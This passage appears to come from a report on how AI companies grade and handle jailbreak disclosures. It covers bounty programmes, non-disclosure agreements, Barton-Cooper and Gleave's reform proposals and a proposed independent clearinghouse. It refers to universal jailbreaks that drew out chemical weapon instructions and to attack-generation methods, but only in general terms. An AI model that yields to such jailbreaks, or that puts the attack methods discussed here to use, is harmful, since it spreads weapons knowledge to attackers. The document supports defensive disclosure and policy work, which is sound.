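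Neither system covers biological or chemical weapons. Tom's Hardware notes that the two documents are very similar and that Anthropic helped found the Forum, but it found no confirmation that Anthropic helped write the framework. Both systems come from the companies whose products they would rate. This matters most for capability gain, because the company that owns a model has the best access to evidence about what it can do.

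### Publishing or withholding attacks

Publishing a jailbreak can increase its severity, because anyone can then copy it. An unpublished jailbreak isn't safe either, since someone else may find it independently. Secrecy also lowers a jailbreak's discoverability score on Anthropic's scale, so a company that grades its own flaws could get a lower severity rating by stopping the person who reported a jailbreak from publishing it.

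In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue for more openness. Barton-Cooper manages research at the training programme MATS, and Gleave runs FAR.AI. Both have reported jailbreaks to companies, so they have direct experience and an interest in the outcome. Without disclosure, they argue, policymakers can't see how large the risk is or how quickly companies fix problems, and other companies may not learn that an attack works on their models. They add that researchers with no good way to report a jailbreak may post it on social media or sell it.

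Barton-Cooper and Gleave also accept the main argument for withholding details, which is that attackers could use a powerful jailbreak before the company fixes it. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking. Such a group may lack the skill to invent an attack but could copy a published one.

They complain that current rules are stricter than this danger requires. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but participants have to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed, unless it consents to disclosure. The agreements also leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn another company that the same attack works on its model. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.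 Barton-Cooper says he emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a more permissive channel for cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement. Submitters can tell other affected companies and can publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, but they aren't paid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference from the weapons programme to outside pressure. Safety may also be a reason, since developers can often patch a software vulnerability after it leaks, but nobody can withdraw leaked instructions for a biological weapon.

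They propose that companies make four changes now:

- Limit non-disclosure agreements to full prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could tell governments and other affected companies at any time.
- Publish the criteria for a severe jailbreak, ideally with appeals to an independent expert.
- Accept reports all year and for many kinds of harm.
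- Share jailbreak data and fixes with one another regularly.

The last of these has already begun. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that its members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use this arrangement.

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at once. It would keep the details secret for a limited time, then help the researcher publish and pay them a bounty from a fund the companies support. Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's existing process, though it still depends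 on companies choosing to respond.

A time limit on secrecy works best if the company can fix the flaw before the limit expires. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it offers feedback forms inside its products instead of a disclosure programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues are a reason for caution about such fixes, because most of the defences they tested had looked strong against known attacks. Even so, a slow fix is a reason for a longer period of secrecy, but the company should still provide a way to report the problem.

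What a researcher publishes matters as much as when. Anyone who can paste text can use a finished universal jailbreak, while a description of a search method helps fewer people, as the months of work behind Boundary Point Jailbreaking suggest. For a learned generator, researchers could publish the success rates and a general account of the training but withhold the trained model, its attacks and the details needed to rebuild it. This would make the results harder for outsiders to check, so an independent group would need confidential access to the generator.
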